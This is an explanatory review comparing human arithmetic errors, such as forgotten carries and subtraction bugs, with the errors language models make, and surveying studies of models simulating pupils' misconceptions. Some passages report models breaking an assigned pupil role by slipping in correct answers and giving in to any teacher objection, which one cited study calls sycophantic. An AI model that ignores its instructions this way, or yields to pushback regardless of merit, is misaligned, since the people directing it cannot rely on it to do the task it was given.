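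In long addition, a person has to recall an addition fact for each column, keep track of their place, and sometimes carry. All of this relies on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information for a few seconds while they use it. In 1978 Graham Hitch showed that people do better at mental arithmetic when they can see the problem or write things down, because they have less to remember.

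Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, asked which part of working memory people use to carry when they add. In a widely used model, people keep words and digits in mind by silently repeating them, and a separate attention system controls what to do next. Furst and Hitch interfered with either the silent repetition or the attention system while university students added pairs of three-digit numbers. The students wrote the answer starting with the units and could make no other notes.

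Repeating the word "the" out loud keeps people from silently rehearsing digits. It raised students' error rate from 16% to 32% when the problem disappeared after four seconds, but had little effect when the problem stayed in view. The students therefore used silent rehearsal mainly to remember the problem.

To occupy attention, the researchers had students recite letters and weekdays in alternation, starting from a given pair: after "C, Thursday" came "D, Friday", then "E, Saturday", with one letter or day every 1.2 seconds. The problem stayed on the screen. These are the shares of sums that students got wrong in two experiments with 24 students each:

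| Experiment and condition | No carry | One carry | Two carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, addition only | 0% | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Second experiment, with reciting | 1.0% | 30.2% | 44.8% |
| Third experiment, addition only | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| Third experiment, with reciting | 2.1% | 22.9% | 34.0% |

Reciting barely affected sums without a carry, so recalling that 3 + 4 = 7 needs little attention. When students recited while adding, errors were far more common in sums with carries, and the recitation also got worse with each additional carry. Sums with carries take longer, so students might have tired of reciting, but when they recited without adding for 15 to 60 seconds, their errors hardly changed however long they went on. When students only added, errors rose slightly with carries, but the rise was not statistically significant, so the evidence that carrying requires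 attention comes mainly from the rows with reciting.

Forgetting to carry, as in 245 + 162 = 307, accounted for 51% and 57% of the wrong digits in these two experiments. Carrying when there was nothing to carry, as in 356 + 213 = 579, accounted for only about 10%. A few students copied a digit from the question into the answer, as in 123 + 561 = 681.

The problems did not cause this imbalance. Students had as many chances to invent a carry as to forget one, because a third of the problems had no carry, a third had one and a third had two. Furst and Hitch suggest that when people's attention lapses, they fall back on the more habitual action, which is to go straight on to the next column, so they usually leave the carry out. They acknowledge that people may instead keep a mental marker for the carry and sometimes lose it.

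In the study by Geary and colleagues, people also took about 0.37 seconds longer to check a two-digit sum if it involved a carry, after allowing for the other digits. Furst and Hitch cite research showing that extended practice reduces the extra time for carrying but does little to speed up recall of arithmetic facts.

An illness left one patient able to repeat only three digits at a time, but he could still solve spoken problems such as 173 + 68 normally. Some people can therefore calculate normally despite poor short-term memory for digits, at least in sums of this size.

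### How often do adults get it wrong?

The students in Furst and Hitch's two later experiments got 4.6% and 6.3% of their sums wrong when they could see the problem and had no other task. That averages roughly 2% per column, but nearly all the errors involved a carry.

Raymond Panko, who has compiled many measurements of human error, puts the usual rate at between 1% and 5% for simple but not trivial actions, such as making a calculation or writing a line of program code. The range holds both in experiments and in real organizations. Skilled people make fewer errors than beginners, but they still make some. Some of the best data on professionals come from about 10,000 inspections of program code in industry, where average error rates ran from 1.9% to 3.7%.

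Such rates are for single actions, and a long calculation has many. Multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper takes at least 20, because a person has to find nine products of single digits, handle the carries and add three rows. If each of 20 actions fails 1% of the time and the person never checks, about 18% of the answers will be wrong. If each fails 5% of the time, about 64% will be wrong. These are rough estimates, since actions differ in difficulty and a person who has just made one error may be more likely to make another. Still, a single percentage for "human accuracy" means little without the length of the task, the time allowed and whether the person could write anything down.

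## Do models make the same errors as people?

A fair comparison requires people and models to answer the same questions, but few studies have done this. Most give models the kinds of problems that psychologists have already tested on people, then check whether the same features make the problems harder for models. Models resemble people most in how they read a problem, and much less in how they calculate.

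### "More" when you have to subtract

Children find arithmetic harder inside a story than as a bare sum. Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, split the solving of a word problem into three steps and tested one known difficulty for children at each step. For each test they generated 500 pairs of new problems, and the two problems in a pair differed in only one respect:

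| Step | Easier for children | Harder for children |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the text | Alice has 5 apples. Bob has 3 fewer than Alice. | Alice has 5 apples. She has 3 more than Bob. |
| Planning the solution | Alice has 5 apples and gives Bob 3. How many does she have left? | Alice has 5 apples. Bob has 3 fewer. How many does he have? |
| Calculating | A sum without a carry, such as 234 + 125 | A sum with a carry, such as 187 + 172 |

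In the first row, Bob has two apples in both problems, but the word "more" suggests adding when the child has to subtract. In the second row, the calculation is 5 − 3 in both problems, but young children can act out a gift by counting, while a comparison requires them to match two sets. The problems in the first two tests could have several steps. In one, a person has 15 desks and gets 18 more, and the question is how many desks someone with 16 fewer has.

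The table shows accuracy on the easier and then the harder version, for some of the models:

| Model | Written steps | Understanding | Planning | Calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | No | 16.4% → 11.8% | 25.4% → 18.2% | 65.6% → 59.6% |
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | Yes | 67.0% → 28.6% | 79.4% → 48.0% | 73.8% → 78.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 32.2% → 22.8% | 61.0% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 99.4% |
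| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 90.4% → 72.4% | 99.2% → 91.4% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

The misleading word lowered accuracy in all 23 combinations of model and prompt, and the drop was statistically significant in 20. The comparison problems were significantly harder than the gift problems in 21 combinations. The one clear exception was Mistral 7B with written steps, which scored 9 points higher on comparisons. Writing out the steps made models more accurate overall but usually widened the gap between the two versions.

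Opedal and colleagues think the most plausible cause is the training text, though they could not check the models' actual training data. In three public collections of word problems, they found an estimated 260 gift problems and 18 comparisons, 15 with a helpful word and 3 with a misleading one. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar of their own problems, it sometimes turned a misleading comparison into a helpful one, which also fits this explanation. They filtered those problems out.

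The study shows that the same wording makes problems harder for both models and children. It does not show that they fail equally often, because no children took these tests.

### Any carry or a close carry

The third test gave a different result. It compared pairs of problems that used three-digit numbers and had the same answer, but only one problem in each pair needed carrying or borrowing. Opedal and colleagues found only one significant difference in 23 tests (p = 0.006). LLaMA2 7B with written steps did 5.6 points *better* on problems with a carry.

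The weakest models show a hint of a carry effect. When they answered directly, all four LLaMA2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters scored 4.8 to 7 points lower on problems with a carry, though none of these drops is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

This seems to conflict with the later studies by Bie and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, which found errors clustered at carries. Those studies probably measured something else. People find any carry harder, whereas models fail mostly where a column adds up to 9 or 10, and a column that adds up to 9 produces no carry.

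Comparing sums with and without a carry would hardly reveal a model that makes errors only when the tens column adds up to 9 or 10. In random sums of two three-digit numbers without a carry, the tens column adds up to 9 in 18% of cases (10 of the 55 possible pairs of digits). In those with a carry from the units or the tens, it adds up to 9 or 10 in 19%. The model would therefore do about equally well on both groups.

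One model, Mistral-7B, appears in both kinds of study. At the error rates Baeumel and colleagues measured on bare three-digit sums, it would get about 95% of first digits right in random sums without a carry and 98.5% in sums with one. In the word problems of Opedal and colleagues, it scored 72.4% without a carry and 72.0% with one.

The length of the numbers also matters, because longer sums contain more close carries. A three-digit sum has on average about 0.4 close carries in its units and tens columns, whereas a 75-digit sum has about 15. A model that fails at 1% of close carries would get only about 0.4% of three-digit sums wrong for this reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also write a three-digit answer as a single token, and they got at least 97.8% of these problems right, so any effect on their accuracy could only be small.

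This explanation is an inference, because nobody has run both tests on the same models with the same numbers. A simple check would be to sort Opedal and colleagues' problems by column sum. Studies of people have not sorted problems this way either, so people might also be slightly worse at columns that add up to 9 or 10.

Models and people differ more clearly in the direction of their errors. The students whom Furst and Hitch tested forgot a carry about five times as often as they invented one. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B made more errors when no carry was due than when one was, while Gemma-2-2B made somewhat more when one was due. The students also got worse with each additional carry, whereas the sums that were easiest for the models in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* had a carry in every column.

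In multiplication, accuracy does tend to be lower when there are more carries. Bolton and colleagues sorted products by how many columns produce a carry in long multiplication. For example, 40 × 22 has none and 99 × 55 has three. Accuracy fell steadily from no carries to a few to many, for every size of number with enough carry-free cases to judge. But products with many carries also have larger digits, so this does not show that carrying itself causes the errors.

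### Time spent on a carry

Carries also slow people down. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, looked for the same effect in models. They gave two open models from OpenAI 168 arithmetic problems, half in digits and half in words, and compared the length of the models' working with the response times of 60 people on the same problems. *Simulating Problem Difficulty in Arithmetic Cognition Through Dynamic Connectionist Models* (2019) had made a similar comparison between people's response times on binary arithmetic and the number of computing steps a small network took.

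Carrying slowed people down significantly when problems were written in digits (p = 0.007), but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, also wrote significantly longer working for digit problems that required a carry, at all three reasoning-effort settings. The smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, reproduced the pattern less well.

Researchers dispute what such matches mean. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues reported that the length of a model's working closely tracked people's response times across seven kinds of reasoning task. Vankov and colleagues objected that models write long working even for 2 + 2, so the length may only reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang replied that a general habit would not make the length depend on something as specific as carrying a digit.

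A narrower version of the objection still holds, though. Writing out the school method takes extra words to record a carry, so a model that imitates this method would write more at a carry whether or not the carry was harder for it. The result also concerns the amount of working, not errors, so it is compatible with Opedal and colleagues' finding that carries did not make models less accurate.

### Errors in the times table

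About two-thirds of adults' wrong answers in the times table are operand errors, such as 4 × 7 = 21. These errors are hard to look for in models because most models now get the whole table right. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked seven versions of Qwen2.5 for every product from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99 and told them to reply with only the integer. He recorded each model's zero-error horizon, the largest n for which the model gets every product of numbers up to n right. He also counted how often the wrong answers were off by exactly a multiple of 10, up to 100.

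| Weights | Zero-error horizon | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Errors off by a multiple of 10, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 78% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 90% |

Sato repeated the test with four other wordings. Every model with at least 1.5 billion weights got all the single-digit products right each time. The adults in Dotan and Friedmann's comparison group made errors on an average of about 7% of the multiplication table, counting very slow answers as errors.

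The few small failures do look like human errors, though each is a single case. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 42 for 1 × 21, an operand error, since 42 is 2 × 21. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1, as if it had added, and people sometimes mix up the two operations too.

Operand errors are probably rare in the larger products, because 90% of the largest model's errors were off by a multiple of 10. Changing one number in a product by 1 changes the answer by the other number, so the products next to 34 × 29 = 986 are 29 or 34 away. An operand error is off by a multiple of 10 mainly when one of the numbers is round or ends in 5. Bolton and colleagues also tested every single-digit product, but they did not check whether the errors matched neighbouring products. Nobody appears to have sorted a model's multiplication errors into the categories that psychologists use for people.

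Sato interprets errors such as 34 × 29 = 1,006 as the kind a person makes in long multiplication, where the last digit is right but a carry is wrong. GPT-5.2 made its first error at 127 × 82, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414. However, being off by a multiple of 10 is weak evidence of a human method, because GPT-J's two-digit sums were often off by 10 whether or not they involved a carry.

In his data, the smallest model's accuracy was modestly correlated with how often a product appears in a large collection of web text (0.27), but the largest model's was almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Psychologists have proposed that frequency also explains why people find 8 × 7 harder than 3 × 2, though the evidence is mixed. If they are right, small models resemble people more than large ones do in this respect.

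### Subtraction without the minus sign

The best-known bug in children's subtraction is taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) uses this mistake as an analogy for models' errors, on the grounds that both come from applying a sensible rule where it does not hold. The closest error that researchers have measured in models involves negative answers.

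In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further. Some were nearly perfect at addition but got only just over half of the subtractions right (about 57% for Qwen3-8B). Nearly all the subtraction errors came from problems with negative answers, such as 3 − 7. Models often gave the right number without the minus sign, answering 4 instead of −4. OLMo-2-13B got 3.7% of these problems right, but 95.6% if the sign is ignored.

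Leaving out the minus sign is as regular an error as a child's bug. It persisted when the researchers wrote the problem as −7 + 3, and five worked examples fixed it only in part. After five examples, Gemma-2-9B got the size right in 95.6% of the problems and the sign right in none. Further training on example conversations removed most of the error, raising the same models' scores to between 88% and 100%. The researchers suggest that the conversations included subtractions with negative answers. Even in models that left out the sign, a probe of the hidden state predicted with more than 99% accuracy whether the answer should be negative, though the models may not use that information.

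But the error differs from the children's bug, which also produces wrong answers when the correct answer is positive. Llama-3.1-70B was almost perfect on problems with positive answers and numbers of up to three digits. If the numbers are random, about two-thirds of such problems require borrowing, and a pupil with the bug would get all of those wrong.

### Human errors and their nearest counterparts

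| Human error | Nearest counterpart in models | Evidence | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand error: 4 × 7 = 21 | 1 × 21 = 42 | Sato | One case; nobody has sorted models' errors by type |
| Answer to another operation: 4 × 7 = 11 | 1 × 1 = 2 | Sato | One case, in a very small model |
| More errors with larger numbers | Accuracy falls as numbers grow | Bie and colleagues, Sato | The causes may differ |
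| Bug: 324 − 65 = 341 | 3 − 7 = 4 | Jobanputra and colleagues | Affects the whole number, not each column; mostly gone after further training |
| Forgotten carry: 245 + 162 = 307 | Wrong carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10 | Bie and colleagues, Baeumel and colleagues, Wen and colleagues | People mostly forget carries, while models also invent them |
| Copying slip: 123 + 561 = 681 | Miscopied result from a tool | Bie and colleagues | No error rates to compare |
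| Adding because the text has the word "more" | The same error | Opedal and colleagues | No children took the same test |

Misalignment errors have no obvious equivalent in this list. A pupil might write a number one column too far left, but has no reason to shift it by three places, as some models with three-digit tokens do. Bie and colleagues call the models' errors idiosyncratic rather than strictly human-like, and attribute this partly to design choices such as the tokenizer.

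### Picking the students' wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can see which wrong option students chose. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 questions with four options each, 807 of them in mathematics. At least 50 students had answered each question, and about 60% of their answers were correct.

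The researchers scored models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, in two ways. In the first, they gave the model all four options and it chose a letter. In the second, they gave it only the question and calculated the probability it assigned to the text of each option. A model that picked one of the three wrong options at random would match the students' most common error a third of the time.

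| Model and method | Wrong answers | Students' most common error | Second most common | Least common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, letter | 1,781 | 51.6% | 32.6% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 72B, letter | 435 | 59.3% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 0.5B, text | 2,116 | 39.0% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 72B, text | 1,323 | 42.6% | 30.8% | 26.5% |
| Random choice | | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Across all the models, the match ranged from 49% to 59% with letters and from 39% to 44% with text. The researchers also compared the probability a model gave to each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. For five models, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 with letters and 0.13 to 0.18 with text. The highest accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

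Models therefore share some of the students' errors. But the text scores are the better guide to what a model might write unprompted, and they are only 5 to 10 points above chance. When models answer with a letter, they can compare the options, and they may choose one because it looks close to the right answer, as anyone might. The test also cannot reveal errors that no student would make, because its wrong options were written with students in mind.

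The rise from 51.6% to 59.3% does not show that larger models err in a more student-like way, because the larger model answered many more questions correctly and the two percentages therefore come from different sets of questions. Liu and colleagues report results only for the six subjects combined, with no separate figures for mathematics or for calculation errors.

### Learning the easy parts first

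Models may also resemble people in the order in which they learn. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* followed a single-layer network as it learned to add five-digit numbers from scratch. The researchers sorted the training examples into three groups by what they required: adding two digits, adding a carry from the previous column, or adding a carry and passing one on to the next.

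The network learned to add two digits first and to use a single carry soon after. Its loss on passing carries along fell more slowly and less smoothly. The delays between learning these three skills were easier to see when it learned to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. The researchers compare this to human learners, who master simple parts of a task before the parts that depend on them.

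Researchers also tested networks with methods that help pupils, such as working from the units. Networks multiplied more accurately when they wrote the units digit first. In long division, which pupils do from the left, writing the units first made networks less accurate. A deeper network got 65.1% of long divisions right when it wrote the answer in the usual order but 30.1% when it wrote the units first.

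The researchers suggest that networks and people may share cognitive processes in arithmetic, but the structure of arithmetic explains these results just as well. Nobody can use a carry reliably without first adding the digits, so almost any learner would pick up the two skills in that order. The study also has no data from children, who learn in a less orderly way. Many go through a stage of consistently using wrong procedures, which the study did not look for in its network. The trained network's attention heads also covered only three neighbouring digits at a time, too few to follow a long chain of carries, whereas a pupil who has learned to carry can follow a chain of any length.

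### Logical fallacies

The evidence that stronger models make more human-like errors comes from logic puzzles, not arithmetic. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a card puzzle to illustrate the kind of error being tested. In the puzzle, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

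It does not follow, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally happens to hold a king. Yet 60% of people in an earlier experiment said yes. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king matches one of them, so they keep that answer and drop the other too early.

The researchers used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and wrote them as stories about subjects such as alchemy. They gave the problems to 38 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured each model's strength by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

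The models' accuracy on these problems averaged 40.6% and had practically no correlation with their strength. But a larger share of the stronger models' wrong answers were the ones the theory predicts for people (a moderate rank correlation of 0.36, p = 0.03). The researchers do not claim to know why, but they mention the possibility that stronger models have trained on more human reasoning, including its fallacies.

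Reversing the order of the statements, which often prevents the fallacy in people, also helped most of the models. It turned 46% of the fallacies of one version of GPT-4o into correct answers, although some of those answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the original question. No people answered the 383 problems, so "human-like" means that an answer fits the theory. The puzzles also depend on how a model reads a text and which possibilities it considers, which makes them more like the first two steps of a word problem than the calculation. Opedal and colleagues found that models showed children's biases in those two steps but not in the calculation.

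## Can a model be told to make a child's errors?

Models made the errors compared so far unprompted. Another test is to ask a model to make one particular human error and see whether it does so consistently. By Brown and Burton's strict definition, a child with a bug makes the same error on every problem that triggers it. A model that shared the bug should do the same, even while a teacher asks questions about the error. If it can't, it doesn't have the bug in the way a child does. Passing would not prove that the model calculates like a child, because a few lines of code can also imitate a bug.

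The ability would also be useful. Teachers in training practise on simulated pupils, and developers use them to test tutoring software.

### Raphael's next problem

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied a simulated third-grader called Raphael, who has the smaller-from-larger bug. He has just calculated 325 − 74 as 351. A teacher then asks how many apples he would have left if he had 325 and she took 30.

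| Column | 325 − 74 | 325 − 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Tens | 7 − 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Raphael's answer | 351 | 315 |
| Correct answer | 251 | 295 |

A faithful simulation would answer 315, but the model playing Raphael answered 295. The researchers call it competence leakage when a simulated learner shows knowledge or skill it is supposed to lack.

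Raphael should still get some problems right. For 325 − 14, the bug gives the correct answer, 311, because no column needs borrowing. The researchers also describe him as knowing subtraction facts up to 20 by heart, so he should answer 9 to 18 − 9, although the bug would give 11. But for 120 − 70, he should confidently answer 150.

Trainee and working teachers talked to three simulated pupils, including Raphael, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat. Xu and colleagues analysed 130 of these conversations. In the subtraction conversations, Raphael departed from his description 251 times in 1,768 replies, or about once every seven replies. The rate across all conversations must be lower, because the researchers selected only conversations with at least one such departure.

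In 66.9% of the subtraction violations, the model used knowledge that Raphael lacks. In another 12.4%, it recognised his error or learned from the teacher when Raphael should not have. One reply explained that he had gone wrong by always taking the smaller digit from the larger, so the model could describe the bug even though it did not keep to it.

The researchers then recreated situations in which a model had shown competence that Raphael's description ruled out. GPT-5.3-chat broke the description again in 61.7% of trials when it saw only the description and the teacher's question, and in 88% to 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. Those conversations may have encouraged further violations, since they averaged about five each and so often contained answers that Raphael should not have given. When the model wrote its own side of the conversation from the start, it broke the description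 in 70.0% of trials.

More capable models generally did better. Extra reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5.5. With it, the model broke the description slightly less often on single questions but more often in conversations. Four language models, including GPT-5.5 itself, marked the responses. Human reviewers agreed with the majority verdict in only 81% of the cases they checked, so small differences mean little.

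### Bugs as programs

To test many bugs at once, researchers need to know exactly what a pupil with each bug would answer. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 misconceptions from the education literature into small programs. Each program takes a problem and produces the pupil's working and wrong answer. One of them borrows without taking 1 from the next column, so it gives 408 − 384 = 124 instead of 24. For a word problem in which a shop has 561 items and sells 526, the same program gives 45 left instead of 35.

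They tested nine models with 4 billion to 120 billion weights. In one task, the model read a description of a misconception and had to apply it. In the others, it saw one problem that a pupil had got wrong and had to predict the pupil's answer to another. The second problem had either the same form as the first or a different one, such as a word problem instead of a plain sum.

| Task | Average of nine models | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
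|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Apply a described misconception | 32.3% | 48.8% | 6.7% |
| Predict from an example, same form | 56.1% | 77.1% | 25.3% |
| Predict from an example, different form | 40.5% | 56.9% | 17.7% |
| Different form, with the pupil's working | 46.5% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

Chen and colleagues point out that the description states the misconception, so the models did not fail because they lacked the rule. They suggest instead that a word such as "distribute" leaves the model to decide exactly where the wrong step goes, and that later training encourages models to correct misconceptions. The scores cannot separate these explanations, because a correct answer and a failed attempt to reproduce the error both count as wrong.

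The better results with examples are also hard to interpret. Prompts with a description had the model simulate the pupil, while prompts with an example had it act as an expert predicting the pupil's answer. Either the example or the change of role could have helped.

In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) found a similar gap using multiple-choice questions whose wrong options teachers had linked to misconceptions. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions but chose the option that matched a given misconception only 66.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% and 40.8%. Random choice among four options would score 25%.

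They tried to narrow the gap without any examples from real pupils. Llama proposed a wrong answer, inferred a misconception that could explain it, and then answered the question as a pupil with that misconception would. For example, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, but a pupil who thinks the range is the largest number would answer 17. If the simulated pupil gave the same wrong answer that Llama had first proposed, the example counted for more in further training. After several rounds, Llama's score rose from 40.8% to only 44.4%.

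### When the teacher objects

A bug should also survive a teacher's objection unless the teacher addresses the cause. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this on seven models. For 182 − 125, a pupil with Raphael's bug answers 63 instead of 57. The researchers gave each model a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, told it to respond as the pupil, and added one of three kinds of feedback:

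- Targeted feedback addresses the real misconception without giving the answer.
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception.
- Generic feedback only tells the pupil that the answer is wrong and to try again.

A pupil who cannot borrow may try something else after generic feedback but should rarely arrive at 57. Do and colleagues therefore measured how much more often a model switched to the correct answer after targeted feedback:

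selective flip score = F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of replies with the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A perfectly selective pupil would score 1. These are results on problems from Chen and colleagues' library:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
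| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The other five models, including the last two in the table, switched to the correct answer 92% to 98% of the time, whatever the feedback. The prompt did not name the misconception, so a model might have failed because it did not know which one to imitate. To test this, the researchers asked the models to explain the wrong answer before giving them feedback. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that matched the misconception but still dropped it when the teacher objected.

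### Training a bug into a model

Further training can make a model follow a wrong procedure reliably. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught 20 algebra misconceptions to three small models that already solved more than 90% of the problems correctly. One misconception was to multiply only the second term in a bracket, so that 2(3x + 4) becomes 3x + 8. After training on 400 worked examples of this error, the model made it on about 90% of the problems where it applied.

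The models needed worked steps to learn the misconceptions well. When the training examples contained only the final wrong answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and some bugs less than 1% of the time. The problem was similar for the Chicago network that failed to learn multiplication from final answers, because in both cases the answers alone did not show the steps that led to them.

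Training models on one misconception also made them get other kinds of equation wrong, including those to which the misconception did not apply, whereas Raphael can still add correctly. Adding correct examples, as few as one for every four with the misconception, largely restored the models' accuracy on those other problems while keeping the misconception. When the researchers taught ten misconceptions at once, the models did not need the extra correct examples, and their accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that training on several wrong methods helps a model tell them from the right one.

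Do and colleagues also trained models to respond selectively to feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write replies in which a pupil corrected the answer after targeted feedback, but kept it, objected or became confused after the other two kinds. After training on about 7,000 of these replies, Qwen3-4B's selective flip score rose by 0.555. When told which reaction to show, GPT-4o-mini produced it almost every time on these problems, and an automatic check rejected only 0.2% of the replies.

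### Missing knowledge or a habit of being right?

Models may fail to reproduce a child's errors because they haven't learned the bug well enough or because their training favours correct and helpful answers. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the second problem the competence paradox, but it tests no models. If the first explanation is right, models should often give other wrong answers, whereas if the second is right, they should tend to give the correct one.

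Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, counted both kinds of failure. They gave models a pupil's flawed working with the final answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting the mistake. The first three rows show results with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Pupil's wrong answer | Correct answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.7% | 70.7% | 3.6% |
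| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 38.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 61.7% | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training on this task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

The strongest model corrected the pupil's mistake most often, which is consistent with a tendency to produce correct answers. Training on this task made Llama, a much smaller model, better at preserving errors, although it is surely worse at mathematics than Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-3.5 wrote the pupils' working, including the examples Llama was trained on, so Llama may have learned GPT-3.5's errors rather than children's.

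The same habit appeared when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to invent working that led to a given wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband adds 5, she uses 3, and 12 remain. The correct answer is 10, but the pupil had answered 4. The model first solved the problem correctly, then reached 4 by subtracting 6 for no good reason.

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting Qwen3.5-397B to simulate a pupil. The usual way is role-play, in which the model plays the pupil. Their method has the model predict what a particular pupil will do next, including any error, and then write a reply to match. They tested both on turns from real tutoring sessions in which the pupil had made an error. Four versions of role-play produced an error on 7% to 18% of these turns, while the prediction method produced one on 52% in one collection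 and 76% in the other. For example, a pupil asked to expand 3(n − 4) had written 3n − 4. All four role-play versions gave the correct 3n − 12, while the prediction method reproduced the pupil's error.

This is good evidence that the model has learned many of the errors it leaves out in role-play. But the method also required the reply to contain the predicted error, so the switch from role-play to prediction doesn't explain the whole result. On a Brazilian science exam, the real students averaged 39%. The simulated students averaged 38% with the step that predicts the pupil's state and errors, and 80% without it. The method's reported scores also imply that only about 37% of its errors in one collection and 25% in the other matched the pupil's.

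Another test is to remove the correct knowledge from the model. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for selected programming concepts, and its simulated novices were more consistent than those that relied on a prompt. If the same holds for subtraction, Raphael's lapses happen because the model can borrow, rather than because it doesn't know his bug.

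The most direct test would compare a base model with the version that developers trained further to be helpful, but nobody appears to have done this for arithmetic bugs. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce answers in set proportions. The base models were unreliable, and in all three model families tested, the version with further training on instructions did worse than its base model, while more pretraining on program code did no harm.

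Researchers could show both versions of the model several of Raphael's worked subtractions and then ask for 325 − 30. If the base model answered 315 and the other answered 295, the later training would be the likely cause of the difference. If both answered 295, the tendency to give the correct answer would already be there after pretraining.

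## Can models and people tell when an answer is wrong?

When Raphael answers 351 to 325 − 74, a teacher can see immediately that the answer is wrong, because subtracting 74 from 325 cannot leave more than 325. Language models' wrong sums are rarely so easy to spot. A reader who checks only the number of digits, the rough size and the last digits will accept 6,003 for 4,738 + 2,265, and any later calculation that uses it will be wrong too.

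Checking whether a product should be odd or even does not help much either. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the last digit of a product wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 89.8% of the time, so the check catches only about one in ten of these errors. The model's general tendency to end products with even digits explains most of this pattern.

### Checking by remainders of 9

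A person can check a sum without redoing it by comparing remainders on division by 9. Adding up a number's digits repeatedly until one digit is left gives its remainder, with 9 counted as 0. This works because 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1, so a digit contributes the same amount in any position.

The digits of 4,738 add up to 22, and 2 + 2 = 4. The digits of 2,265 add up to 15, and 1 + 5 = 6. Since 4 + 6 = 10, and 1 + 0 = 1, the digits of the correct sum must also reduce to 1.

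| Answer | What went wrong | Sum of digits | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,003 | Nothing | 10 | 1 | Passes |
| 6,003 | No carry into the thousands | 9 | 0 | Fails |
| 6,903 | No carry into the hundreds | 18 | 0 | Fails |
| 49,645 | First number shifted one place to the left | 28 | 1 | Passes |

Casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by 9, always catches an answer whose only fault is one wrong carry, because the carry changes the answer by a power of 10 and so changes the remainder by 1. The check misses any answer that is off by a multiple of 9, such as 63 for 9 × 9. A wrong number picked at random passes one time in nine.

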